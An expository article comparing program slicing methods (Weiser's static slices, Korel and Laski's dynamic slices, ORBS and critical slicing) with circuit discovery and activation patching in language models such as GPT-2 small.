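# Program slicing and circuit discovery: extracting the part of a program or neural network that determines an output

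## Programs and neural networks as graphs of dependence

Program slicing and circuit discovery both reduce a large computation to the part that produces one chosen output. In program slicing, a programmer picks a variable at some point in the source code, and a tool keeps only the statements that can affect its value there. Circuit discovery applies to trained neural networks, mostly language models. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a type of sentence with the right name, and searches for a small set of the network's components and connections that accounts for it.

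Program slicing is about forty years older than circuit discovery. Mark Weiser introduced it in his 1979 doctoral thesis and developed it in a conference paper, *Program Slicing* (1981), and a journal paper of the same title (1984). He intended it for debugging and maintenance. Someone tracing a wrong value through a long, unfamiliar program doesn't need most of the code, and an earlier study had found that experienced programmers mentally sliced programs as they debugged. Weiser defined slicing and gave an algorithm for it. The programmer supplies a slicing criterion, consisting of a statement and a set of variables, which Weiser describes as a window for observing the program's behaviour.

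Circuits research began in 2020 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues), which studied an image classifier and defined a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network". The graph's nodes were features, such as a detector for curved lines, and its edges were the weights between them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to transformers, the design behind current language models, starting with toy versions of at most two layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) then traced a circuit of 26 components by hand in a real language model, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search. At least one paper, *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), explicitly applied program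 slicing to neural networks.

### Dependence in a program

The program below comes from a tutorial by Gallagher and Binkley, *Program Slicing* (2008).

```
1   x = 10
2   y = 67
3   a = 20
4   if (x > 0)
5       a = 21
6   c = a + 2
```

Each line is a statement, or single instruction, and x, y, a and c are variables, which are named places that hold values. Line 4 tests whether x is greater than 0, and the computer carries out line 5 only if it is. Suppose we are interested in the value of c at line 6.

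Line 6 uses a, so its result depends on whichever line last set a. This relation is called data dependence. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) defines it using two sets: Def(i), the variables that statement i sets, and Ref(i), the variables whose values it uses. Statement j is data dependent on statement i if some variable is in both Def(i) and Ref(j), and the program has a path from i to j along which nothing sets that variable again. Line 6 is data dependent on line 5 through a. It is also data dependent on line 3, because if a run skips line 5, a still holds 20 at line 6. Line 4 is data dependent on line 1 through x.

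Line 4 sets no variable, so an analysis that followed only data would miss it, even though its test affects the value of c. Weiser makes this point with a similar five-line program. Such an analysis leaves out control dependence, which holds when one statement decides whether another runs. Tip defines it using post-dominance. Statement j post-dominates i if every path from i to the end of the program goes through j. Statement j is control dependent on i if j does not post-dominate i, but there is a path from i to j on which j post-dominates every statement in between. Line 5 is control dependent on line 4, since one path from the test goes through line 5 and another goes around it. Line 6 is not, since both paths reach it.

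The program can be drawn as a graph with a node for each statement and an arrow for each dependence. A slice consists of every node from which the arrows lead, directly or through other nodes, to the point of interest. Following the arrows backward from c at line 6 leads to lines 5 and 3, from line 5 to the test at line 4, and from there to line 1. No arrow leaves line 2, so the slice omits y = 67. If the criterion is x at line 4 instead, only line 1 matters.

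Since x is always 10, the test always succeeds and the 20 from line 3 never reaches c, yet Gallagher and Binkley's slice keeps line 3. The arrows show which influences the program's layout allows, without accounting for the values that would rule some of them out. Weiser calls such slices conservative, meaning that they may keep too much but never drop a part that matters.

### A language model as a graph

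Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 that is tiny by today's standards. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model rates it to come next.

Between input and output, each token position carries a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a list that encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers follow, and each has two stages. In the first stage twelve attention heads run side by side, each taking information from some token positions and adding it to the stream at others. In the second stage an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary artificial neurons) transforms what has accumulated at each position and adds its result too. As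 Elhage and colleagues stress, the residual stream does no processing of its own. It is a running sum:

*final stream = embedding + outputs of all 144 heads + outputs of all 12 MLP layers*

The model rescales this sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to obtain the logits.

It is natural to draw the model as a graph because each component's input is a sum. A head in the ninth layer receives one list of numbers, which is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the components in the eight layers below. Each term in the sum can count as an edge from the component that produced it. Components in distant layers are therefore directly connected, even though the software that runs the model adds the terms in order and never stores the edges separately. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) draws a small transformer this way, splitting the single addition into many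 lines.

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small: the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the input and the logits. There are roughly 32,000 edges, more than the 12,403 possible pairs of nodes, because each head uses the stream three times, to compute a query, a key and a value. The query and key together determine how strongly one position draws on another, and the value is the information that gets moved. Counting each of these as a separate input gives 31,320 edges into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP layers and 157 into the logits, or 32,491 in all. In this setting, a circuit is a subset of those edges together with the nodes they join.

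GPT-2 small's graph resembles a program's, but the two differ in ways that affect every method built on them. GPT-2 small has no counterpart to the test on line 4. Every head and every MLP layer runs on every input, so all the edges are data dependences. Attention is the closest thing to a test because it controls which positions contribute to which others, but it does so by multiplying values by weights between 0 and 1, and the computation never branches.

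A more serious difference is that the network's graph has hardly any missing edges. In the six-line program, y = 67 had no arrow to anything, so tracing the arrows backwards was enough to discard it. In GPT-2 small, every component feeds every component in later layers and, through the final sum, the logits. Tracing backwards from the logits therefore returns the whole model, which is conservative but useless. To get anything smaller, a researcher has to determine how much each edge affects the output in question, and the graph does not contain that information.

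The choice of nodes is also less settled for networks than for programs. A programmer divides a program into statements when writing it, whereas an analyst must choose how finely to divide a network. Conmy and colleagues list several options, from whole heads and MLP layers down to individual neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into heads, neurons or layers, since a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If they are right, an edge between two heads may combine several dependences that a better division would separate.

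### Measuring an effect by activation patching

The standard way to find out what an edge or node contributes is to alter it and observe the effect on the output. The usual example is a task that Wang and colleagues named indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The first clause introduces two names and the second repeats one of them, so the correct continuation is the other name, "John".

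The score for this task is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

*logit difference = logit(John) − logit(Mary)*

A positive value means the model makes John more probable than Mary. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calculates that a difference of 3.5 makes John about 33 times as probable as Mary (e to the power 3.5), because probabilities grow exponentially with logits. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name was more probable than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to other words.

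*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons for preferring the difference to that probability. First, subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels out whatever raises both equally, such as a component that makes names in general more likely at this point in the sentence. Second, because the final stream is a sum, each component adds its own amount to the difference (apart from the rescaling at the end), whereas its effect on the probability depends on what all the other components have added.

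The experiment also needs a second prompt, the corrupted prompt, which matches the original except for the feature under study. Here it can keep the opening clause and begin the main clause with "Alice". No name now appears twice, the sentence gives no reason to choose between John and Mary, and the logit difference should fall to somewhere near zero. Activation patching then takes three runs of the model:

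1. Run the original prompt and note the logit difference.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations, that is, the numbers that each component puts out.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with its saved value from the corrupted run. Let everything after it compute as usual, and note the new logit difference.

If the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0 when the chosen component is a head in the eighth layer, that head's output carried information about the repeated name that the model used to favour John. If the difference stays at 3.5, the head's output may have been much the same in both runs, or nothing later in the model may have used the change. Another component may also have compensated for the loss, which is one reason to be careful with a null result.

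The same method can test a single edge. Overwriting a head's output changes the input to every later component. To test only the edge from one head to another, the experimenter subtracts the first head's current output from the second head's input and adds the saved output, leaving all other inputs unchanged. This is possible because the input is a sum. Conmy and colleagues' automated search consists largely of repeating this test on one edge after another.

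Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the original prompt into the corrupted one. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, takes an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that one activation was sufficient to carry the difference. Overwriting parts of a correct run, as in the IOI example, tests whether those parts were necessary. The two tests may identify different components.

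In either direction, a patch reveals only what differs between the two prompts. A component that detects that a name comes next produces nearly the same output whether the main clause begins with Mary or Alice. Swapping its outputs therefore changes almost nothing, and the component appears unimportant even if the model needs it to produce a name at all. Changing the corrupted prompt changes what the experiment can detect. Wang and colleagues replaced all three names with unrelated ones. Khadka describes a swap that changes the answer, so that the second run makes a different name more likely instead of favouring neither. Heimersheim and Nanda list several variants of the IOI sentence, each tracing a different property, such as the identity of the names or their positions.

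### What a comparison has to explain

A slicing criterion specifies a statement and some variables, and a slice must reproduce the values of those variables at that statement on every input on which the original program halts. Circuit discovery requires more choices: a set of prompts, a set of corrupted prompts, a way of dividing up the model, and a task metric such as the logit difference. The metric resembles the chosen variables in that both pick out the output of interest, but a slice either reproduces a variable's value or does not, while a circuit can score better or worse on a metric. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* builds its criterion from a set of input samples and a set of output neurons, and keeps whatever contributes to those outputs above a set threshold. It is unclear whether the counterpart of the criterion in circuit discovery is the metric alone or the metric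 together with the prompts and the rest of the set-up.

A program slice must compute the same value of c as the full program, but a circuit can be useful even if it only approximates the model's output. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with average values, the logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. They report this as 87% of the model's performance, which is a good score by the field's standards. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that a circuit restoring about 90% may be more useful than a complete one.

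The circuit also changes with the inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a simple copying task fixed and varied only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The search returned structurally different circuits for common and rare tokens. Repeated searches at the same frequency level also returned different circuits, although the circuits were largely interchangeable in use. Why is the extracted part of a network approximate and tied to the chosen inputs, when the extracted part of a program can be exact for all inputs?

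## Static and dynamic program slices

The slices described so far are static, meaning that they give the chosen variables the same values as the full program on every input for which the program halts. A static slice may contain statements that have no effect on those variables, because no algorithm can find all such statements. A dynamic slice only has to match the program on one input, so it can be much smaller.

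### The values a slice must preserve

Weiser illustrates the definition with a short program that reads two numbers and prints two results:

```
1   BEGIN
2   READ(X, Y)
3   TOTAL := 0.0
4   SUM := 0.0
5   IF X <= 1
6       THEN SUM := Y
7       ELSE BEGIN
8           READ(Z)
9           TOTAL := X * Y
10      END
11  WRITE(TOTAL, SUM)
12  END.
```

READ takes values from the input, := sets a variable, and WRITE prints. If X is 1 or less, the program copies Y into SUM and leaves TOTAL at zero. Otherwise it reads a third number, Z, which it never uses, and sets TOTAL to X times Y. The markers on lines 1, 7 and 10 only group statements.

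Weiser describes a run of a program by its state trajectory, a list of pairs:

*(n₁, s₁), (n₂, s₂), …, (nₖ, sₖ)*

Each n is a statement, and s holds the value of every variable just before that statement runs. With 3, 4 and 7 as input, the program runs lines 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 11 and 12. The last pair in its trajectory is line 12 with the values X = 3, Y = 4, Z = 7, TOTAL = 12 and SUM = 0.

A slicing criterion (i, V) consists of a statement i and a set of variables V. It defines a projection of the trajectory that keeps only the pairs whose statement is i and, within those pairs, only the values of the variables in V. For the criterion (12, {TOTAL}), the projection of the run above contains one value, TOTAL = 12. If statement i is inside a loop, the projection has an entry for each pass, and a slice must reproduce the whole sequence of values in order.

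A program S is a slice of a program P on a criterion if it meets two conditions:

1. Deleting zero or more statements from P yields S.
2. Whenever P halts on an input, S also halts on it, and the projections of the two trajectories are the same.

The full program always meets both conditions, so every criterion has at least one slice. The slice need not contain statement i itself. For example, the slice on X at line 9 is just READ(X, Y), since nothing else sets X. Because this slice omits line 9, the second condition compares the value of X at the nearest later statement that the slice contains, the END on line 12.

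The second condition covers only inputs on which P halts because, as Weiser explains, there is no way to guarantee that a slice will run forever whenever the original does. In Gallagher and Binkley's example, an endless loop keeps setting x to 1 and is followed by the line y = 2. The slice on y is that last line alone, so it halts even though the original program never reaches that line.

### Weiser's backward algorithm

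Weiser's algorithm finds a slice by working backward from the criterion. It uses only the order in which statements can run and each statement's DEF and REF sets. At every statement it keeps a set of relevant variables, meaning those whose values just before that statement could still affect the criterion. Three rules produce these sets:

- At statement i, the variables in V are relevant.
- If statement n can run immediately before statement m, any variable that is relevant at m and that n does not set is also relevant at n.
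- If n sets a variable that is relevant at m, every variable that n uses is relevant at n.

For the criterion (12, {TOTAL}), TOTAL is relevant at lines 12 and 11. Line 9 computes TOTAL from X and Y, so X and Y are relevant at line 9, and also at line 8, which sets neither of them. On the other branch, line 6 sets only SUM, so TOTAL stays relevant. The test on line 5 can lead to either branch, so X, Y and TOTAL are all relevant there and at line 4. Line 3 sets TOTAL without using any variable, so only X and Y are relevant there, and line 2 sets both.

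A statement enters the slice if it sets a variable that is relevant immediately afterward. Lines 9, 3 and 2 qualify. The algorithm then adds each test that controls whether one of these statements runs, which brings in line 5. The test uses X, so the algorithm treats (5, {X}) as a further criterion and works backward from there. Only line 2 sets X, and the slice already contains it. No other test controls any of these statements, so the algorithm stops. The slice on TOTAL contains these statements, plus the markers needed to make it a valid program:

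```
2   READ(X, Y)
3   TOTAL := 0.0
5   IF X <= 1
        THEN
        ELSE
9           TOTAL := X * Y
```

The slice on Z at line 12 shows why the algorithm must repeat its steps. The first pass finds only line 8, which reads Z and uses no other variable. Line 8 runs only if the test on line 5 fails, so the algorithm adds that test to the slice. The test uses X, so the algorithm adds line 2 on the second pass. More deeply nested programs may need more passes, but the process always ends because the slice only grows and the program has finitely many statements. For a program with n statements and e possible steps from one statement to the next, Weiser gives a worst-case running time proportional to n × e × log e and reports that practical times seem much shorter.

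Tip notes an error in the 1984 paper's definition of the branch step. The printed formula collects the statements that a relevant statement controls, but it should collect the tests that control a relevant statement. Weiser's 1981 paper states this relation correctly.

Tip also points out that the algorithm never keeps an output statement. WRITE sets no variable and controls no other statement, so nothing can depend on it, and the slice on TOTAL omits line 11. This is awkward for a programmer who wants to know why a program printed the wrong number. Tip describes how Susan Horwitz and Thomas Reps remedy this by treating each WRITE as an assignment to a variable that holds everything printed so far. A programmer can then put that variable in the criterion.

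### Why no algorithm always finds the smallest slice

Weiser calls a slice statement-minimal if no other slice on the same criterion has fewer statements. He shows that no algorithm can find such a slice for every program, using this fragment:

```
1   read(X)
2   if (X)
        (any code that does not involve X)
3       X := 1
4   else X := 2
5   write(X)
```

Suppose the criterion is X at line 5. If the inserted code halts, some runs go through line 3 and reach line 5 with X equal to 1, so the slice needs line 3. If the inserted code never halts, the whole program halts only when the test sends it to line 4. A slice then has to be correct only for those runs, in which X is always 2, so the smallest slice omits line 3.

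An algorithm that always found the smallest slice would therefore reveal whether the inserted code halts. That code could be any program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

Besides halting, a slicer would need to determine whether a statement has any effect. The statement x := x + 0 has none, so a slice could omit it, but it sets and uses x, just as x := x * 2 does. An algorithm that uses only DEF and REF can't distinguish the two statements and keeps both. A more sophisticated tool could recognise this case, but as Weiser observes, no algorithm can decide in general whether two pieces of code compute the same function.

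Laurence (2007), in *Characterizing minimal semantics-preserving slices of function-linear, free, liberal program schemas*, describes this limitation of static slicers. They delete a statement only if the deletion would be safe in every program with the same structure, whatever its functions and tests compute. In one example, a program sets v to g() and then, if some test succeeds, sets v to g() again. The second assignment repeats the first, so a slice on v could drop it and the test. Most slicers treat the two occurrences of g as different functions, so they keep both assignments and the test.

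Even if an algorithm considers structure alone, it can keep more than it has to. Weiser gives this program, with the criterion Z at line 10:

```
1   A := constant
2   WHILE P(K) DO
3       IF Q(C) THEN
4           B := A
5           X := 1
        ELSE
6           C := B
7           Y := 2
8       K := K + 1
9   Z := X + Y
10  WRITE(Z)
```

P and Q stand for arbitrary tests. The first pass of the algorithm finds lines 5, 7 and 9, which compute Z, and then adds the tests on lines 2 and 3 because they control lines 5 and 7. The slice also contains line 1, because the test on line 3 uses C, line 6 sets C from B, line 4 sets B from A, and line 1 sets A.

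However, line 1 can't affect Z. For the value of A to reach C, the loop must go through line 4 on one pass and line 6 on a later one. The first of those passes also sets X to 1, and the second sets Y to 2. Neither value changes after that, so Z is 3 whatever the result of the test on line 3. Line 4 only passes A along, so it could also be left out. Weiser stresses that this reasoning needs no knowledge of what P and Q compute, so a better analysis of the same information could have left out line 1. He expects such cases to be rare.

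Laurence proves that the algorithm does as well as any structure-based method could on programs that meet three conditions: no function appears twice, every path through the code is possible for some choice of functions and tests, and no two assignments along a path are guaranteed to produce the same value. Weiser's example breaks the last condition because its loop can set X to 1 more than once. When a program meets all three conditions, anything unnecessary in its slice is there because the algorithm ignores what the functions compute.

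Arrays and pointers add further uncertainty. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory location, and two pointers that hold the same location are called aliases. If a slicer can't determine which location a pointer holds, it has to allow for every possibility. *CausalRepair* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to fix faulty programs, attributes the redundant code in static slices to this need to assume all possible branches and aliases.

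In each of these cases, the algorithm cannot determine whether the statement is needed, so it keeps it. The slice is therefore conservative and can still produce exact values even though the analysis is imprecise.

### Slices of a single run

A programmer who is debugging usually has one run that went wrong. In *Dynamic Program Slicing* (1988), Korel and Laski proposed slicing the program for that run alone. Their criterion is (x, I^q, V), where x is the input, I^q is statement I at position q in the run, and V is again a set of variables. The position matters because a statement in a loop can run repeatedly, and the programmer may care about only one execution.

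A dynamic slice, like a static one, comes from deleting statements. When it runs on input x, it must meet three conditions:

1. Up to the criterion, it runs the same statements in the same order as the original, apart from the deleted ones.
2. When it reaches the criterion, the variables in V have the same values as in the original.
3. It contains statement I.

The first condition is strict enough that if a loop repeats five times before the criterion and the slice includes that loop, it must also repeat five times in the slice. Korel and Laski added the third condition after finding that programmers could get confused when a static slice omitted the statement they had asked about.

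To compute a slice, Korel and Laski record the run and trace dependences backward through it. They start with the steps that last set the variables in V and any tests that controlled whether I ran at position q. They then add the steps that last set the variables used in those steps, along with the tests that controlled those steps, and repeat until they find nothing new. If they add one execution of a statement, they also add all its other executions up to the criterion, with their dependences. Without this rule, the slice might run a statement a different number of times than the original program does.

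With X = 0 and Y = 4, Weiser's program runs lines 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 11 and 12. The criterion here is TOTAL at line 12, the seventh step. Line 3, TOTAL := 0.0, is the last executed line to set TOTAL. It uses no variables and no test controls it, so the dynamic slice contains only line 3 and the END at the criterion, leaving out even the READ.

With X = 3, Y = 4 and any value for Z, the program runs lines 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 11 and 12. In this run, line 9 is the last to set TOTAL, using X and Y, which come from line 2. The slice keeps both lines, along with line 5, whose test sent the program to line 9. It omits line 3 because line 9 overwrote the zero that line 3 had assigned to TOTAL.

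| Statement | Static slice on TOTAL | Dynamic slice, X = 0, Y = 4 | Dynamic slice, X = 3, Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: READ(X, Y) | kept | deleted | kept |
| 3: TOTAL := 0.0 | kept | kept | deleted |
| 5: IF X <= 1 | kept | deleted | kept |
| 9: TOTAL := X * Y | kept | deleted | kept |

Each dynamic slice gives the correct total for the input it was made for, but the slice for X = 0 would leave TOTAL at zero on every other input too.

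The slice for X = 0 omits the test on line 5, even though the test affected TOTAL in that run, since line 9 would have run if it had failed. Korel and Laski's method follows only the steps that set a value or led to a step that did, and here the test prevented a step. A dynamic slice can therefore leave out the mistake a programmer is looking for. If the programmer had meant to write X < 1, for example, then with X = 1 and Y = 4 the program would leave TOTAL at 0 when it should be 4. The dynamic slice would again contain only line 3 and the END, so it would reproduce the wrong value without including the faulty test, which the static slice does include.

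Korel and Laski's example is a fifteen-line program that sorts an array. A static slice on the array is the whole program. When the input is the two-element array (2, 4), which is already in order, the dynamic slice on the second element contains only the input and output lines. It helps that Korel and Laski treat each element as a separate variable, which is possible because a run of the program shows which element each step used. A simple static slicer can't always determine which element a statement will change, so it treats the whole array as one variable.

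For the first element of the same array, their slice has seven lines, including a loop that copies the element into a variable called min and then copies it back. On this input, those two copies change nothing. The input and output lines alone would leave the first element at 2 and satisfy all three conditions. Dynamic slices computed from dependences are conservative too, because the method records which step last set a variable but does not check whether that step changed its value.

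Korel and Laski write that finding the smallest dynamic slice is undecidable, as it is for static slices. This claim seems too strong for their definition. A candidate slice must follow the path of the original, so running it for at most q steps shows whether it qualifies. A program with n statements has at most 2ⁿ candidates, so a computer could in principle test them all.

In practice this would take far too long, since a program of 100 statements has about 10³⁰ candidates. *On the computational complexity of dynamic slicing problems for program schemas* (Laurence, Danicic and Hierons, 2017) proves that even deciding whether a program has any dynamic slice smaller than itself is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do this for every program in a time that grows only polynomially with the program's size. The problem is also NP-hard under a looser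 definition they propose, which allows smaller slices because the slice doesn't have to follow the original path. Methods that trace dependences along the run are fast and correct, but Laurence and colleagues note that they sometimes return the whole program when a smaller slice exists. Observation-based slicing instead deletes code and runs what is left, but it tests only some of the candidates.

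### How large slices are in practice

Slicers can't guarantee the smallest slice, so their usefulness depends on how much they remove from real programs. In the 1981 paper, Weiser took three slices from each of four Fortran programs, using variables printed near the end. In three of the programs, the average slice was between a quarter and two-fifths of the code. The largest of these had 380 lines, and its slices averaged 100.

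The fourth program was a 15-line routine for multiplying matrices. Nearly all its slices contained every statement, because everything in the routine contributes to one result, the product. Tracing backward from GPT-2 small's logits returns the whole model for much the same reason. Slicing can still shorten some mathematical code, and it reduced another routine from the same library from 67 lines to 25.

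For the 1984 paper, Weiser sliced 19 compilers written by students, each with 500 to 900 executable statements. He took a slice for every output statement and then merged slices that differed by fewer than 30 statements. The merged slices averaged about 44% of the program, with a median of 40%. Merging makes slices larger, so these figures somewhat overstate the size of the original slices.

The slices also overlapped considerably. On average, only about 6% of a merged slice's statements appeared in no other merged slice of the same compiler. Weiser attributes this overlap to how closely the parts of a compiler depend on one another. The 1981 paper describes a compiler of about 500 statements, 115 of which appeared in every nontrivial slice. Most of these were in the scanner, which reads the source code and which almost every other part of the compiler needs.

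In a much larger study, *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007), Binkley, Gold and Harman computed every slice of 43 programs, the largest with 136,000 lines. With their most precise slicer, the average slice was just under a third of the program. This is probably a better guide to typical slice size than Weiser's figure, because it covers many more programs and all possible criteria, not only output statements.

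The 2007 study also measured what makes slices larger. The biggest factor was ignoring calling context, which made slices 50% larger. Large programs consist of procedures, named blocks of code that other parts of the program can call. Suppose procedures A and B both call procedure Q, and the criterion is in A. Tracing backward from the criterion leads into Q, and from the start of Q back to its callers. A slicer that ignores calling context doesn't track which call led it into Q, so it also follows the path into B, although no value that passes from B through Q returns to A. Weiser's method makes this mistake because it extends a slice from a procedure to all its callers, however it reached that procedure.

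Keeping or removing whole functions instead of single statements made slices 33% larger. Changes to the preliminary analyses, including pointer analysis, which determines what each pointer can refer to, had about a tenth as much effect. The excess that *CausalRepair* attributes to aliases may therefore be small, or some of it may be hard to remove with better pointer analysis.

These figures don't show how much of a static slice is superfluous. A slice may contain a third of the program because all of that third matters. To investigate this, Szegedi, Gergely and colleagues ran 20 to 100 test cases on each of five open-source Java programs of 340 to 17,447 lines, and took the union of the dynamic slices for each criterion. In *Verifying the Concept of Union Slices on Java Programs*, they report that these unions contained 5% to 20% of the program, while the static slices contained 25% to 45%.

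In Weiser's small program, the union of the two dynamic slices on TOTAL contains lines 2, 3, 5 and 9, the same statements as the static slice. Szegedi and colleagues expect such a match only in trivial programs. In larger programs, the union is a lower bound on the statements that can take part in a real dependence, and the static slice is an upper bound. They found that the unions stopped growing after a number of representative tests, typically when further tests no longer reached new code. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the gap between the two bounds comes from dependences that never occur. A run through code already covered can still produce a new dependence if the values are different, and no finite set of tests rules that out.

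## Slicing by deleting code and running it again

The slicers described so far choose statements by tracing dependences and never run the slice to check it. A more direct method is to delete a statement, run what is left and see whether the chosen variable still takes the same values.

*ORBS* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2014) describes the two approaches by the order of their steps. A typical dynamic slicer follows "execute–observe–select". It runs the intact program, records the run, and traces dependences through the record to select the statements to keep. The ORBS tool follows "delete–execute–observe", which the paper calls observation-based slicing.

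ORBS was designed to slice software written in several languages. A dependence analysis has to be built separately for each language, and it can't trace through a library that comes only in compiled form. ORBS needs only text files to delete lines from and the tools programmers already use to build and run the software.

### The ORBS algorithm

The criterion is (v, l, I), where v is a variable, l is a line and I is a set of inputs. As in Weiser's definition, a slice S of a program P is made by deleting statements from P, but S has to match P only on the inputs in I. On each of these inputs, P and S must both halt, and v must take the same sequence of values at line l.

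Unlike Korel and Laski's dynamic slice, S does not have to follow the path of the original run. ORBS searches for such a slice as follows:

1. Insert a line just before l that writes the value of v to a file. Build the program, run it on every input in I, and save the values.
2. Starting from the last line of the program, delete one line and try to build the rest. If the build fails, delete the line above it as well, and continue up to a fixed maximum number of lines, called the deletion window.
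3. If a build succeeds, run the result on every input in I. Keep the deletion if the values are identical to the saved ones. Otherwise, put the lines back.
4. Move up and repeat until reaching the first line.
5. If that pass deleted anything, start again from the bottom. Stop after a pass in which no deletion succeeds.

Each attempt starts from the program as the earlier deletions have left it. Gallagher and Binkley's six-line program shows the effect, with c after line 6 as the criterion:

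```
1   x = 10
2   y = 67
3   a = 20
4   if (x > 0)
5       a = 21
6   c = a + 2
```

The full program sets c to 23. Line 6 has to stay because it sets c, and line 5 has to stay because c would otherwise be 22. Line 4, the test, can be deleted because line 5 then runs unconditionally and c is still 23. Line 3 can be deleted because line 5 overwrites its value, line 2 because nothing uses y, and line 1 because nothing uses x once the test is deleted. The slice is therefore lines 5 and 6, whereas the static slice keeps everything except line 2. Korel and Laski's method would also drop line 3, but it would keep line 1 and the test, because the test made line 5 run.

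The deletion window is there for lines that can't go separately. Suppose the criterion is y at the end of this fragment:

```
1   if (x < 0) {
2       print x;
3   }
4   y = 42;
```

The slicer can delete line 2 on its own. Deleting only line 1 or only line 3 leaves an unmatched brace, and the build fails. Once line 2 is gone, lines 1 and 3 are adjacent, so a window of two lines can remove both. Binkley and colleagues found that a maximum window size of three lines works well.

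ORBS tries deletions from the bottom of the program up because programs usually define a variable before they use it. It often can't delete a definition until it has deleted all the uses, so starting from the top tends to require an extra pass.

When ORBS stops, deleting any single line would change the values or break the build, but a combination of lines may still be removable. For example, a program might contain x = x + 1 followed immediately by x = x - 1. Deleting either line alone changes x, but deleting both does not. ORBS never tries deleting both, because it widens the window only when a build fails, and here each single deletion builds. A parallel version tries several window sizes at once and accepts the largest that works, so it would remove this pair. It would not remove the same two lines if they were far apart.

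ORBS needs far fewer attempts than trying every combination of lines. Binkley, Gold and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Tree- and Line-Oriented Observational Slicing*, put the worst case for ORBS at about L² × w attempts, where L is the number of lines and w the number of window sizes. Each pass makes up to w attempts at each line and, in the worst case, deletes only one line.

### Critical slicing

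An older method also deletes code but tests each statement separately. *Critical Slicing for Software Fault Localization* (DeMillo, Pan and Spafford, 1996) calls a statement critical if deleting it changes the behaviour at the criterion, and the critical slice consists of these statements. *The efficiency of critical slicing in fault localization* (Al-Khanjari, Woodward and colleagues) connects the method with mutation testing, where testers make small changes to a program, such as deleting a statement, to see whether their tests detect them.

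In the simplest version, the slicer deletes one line from the intact program, builds and runs the rest, and notes whether anything changed. It then restores the line and moves to the next. At the end, it removes every line whose deletion made no difference. This takes only one build per line, but the slicer never tests the combined deletion. Binkley and colleagues show how it can fail with a short C program. Reduced to its essentials, it has five lines, and the criterion is y after the last one:

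```
1   int x = 0, y = 0, a = 0, b = 0;
2   a = 1;
3   b = 1;
4   x = 5 / (a + b);
5   if (x > 0) y = 1; else y = 2;
```

In the full program, a + b is 2, and since C discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers, x is 2 and y is 1. Without line 2, a stays at 0, so a + b is 1, x is 5 and y is still 1. The same happens without line 3. Neither line is critical, so critical slicing removes both. Then a + b is 0, and the program crashes when line 4 divides by zero.

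ORBS works upwards, so it deletes line 3 before trying to delete line 2. The trial run without both lines crashes, so ORBS keeps line 2. If it started at the top, it would delete line 2 and keep line 3. Both results are valid slices, and neither line is more necessary than the other. When either of two lines can replace the other, testing each deletion alone makes both seem unnecessary. The same problem arises in neural networks, where some components can also replace each other.

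This also happens in less contrived code. *Observation-Based Slicing* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2013) describes a small application in which a Python script calls a C program to find out which currency symbol and decimal point the computer uses. The script then passes text containing both to a Java program that counts dots. The script first sets the variable `currency` to "?" and later replaces this with the answer from the C program. The dot count is the same with either value, so either assignment can be deleted. If both are deleted, the script fails because `currency` has no value.

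In this case, the choice affects what else ORBS can delete. If it works from the top, it removes the line with "?" and keeps both calls to the C program. If it works from the bottom, it removes the call for the currency symbol. The C program then receives only requests for the decimal point, so ORBS can also delete the test that distinguishes the two requests.

Critical slices can be too large as well as too small. Some lines can be deleted only after another line is gone, such as the definition of a variable that another unneeded line still uses, or one of a pair of braces. These lines always look critical when every other line is still in place.

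### Tests on ten programs

Binkley and colleagues compared these methods on ten programs in several languages, with 37 criteria. Of the 37 critical slices, 21 did not build and 5 gave different values at the criterion, which left 11 valid ones. By the paper's line counts, each of these 11 was more than twice as long as the corresponding ORBS slice, and one was five times as long.

They also tried delta debugging, a method for reducing a failing input or program to a small part that still fails. It first tries to delete large chunks, then divides them into smaller ones when no deletion succeeds. One successful deletion can remove hundreds of lines, but the plain form ends by trying to delete single lines, so it can't remove matching braces. They therefore also tested a version that switches to a deletion window when the chunks reach one line.

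The table gives the results for the two largest programs, a text editor called Notepad (1,481 lines) and *concordance* (1,490 lines).

| Method | Notepad: builds | Notepad: lines deleted | concordance: builds | concordance: lines deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBS, from the bottom | 7,844 | 1,162 | 6,408 | 1,191 |
| ORBS, from the top | 9,681 | 1,193 | 6,596 | 1,210 |
| Delta debugging | 109,376 | 956 | 81,672 | 1,047 |
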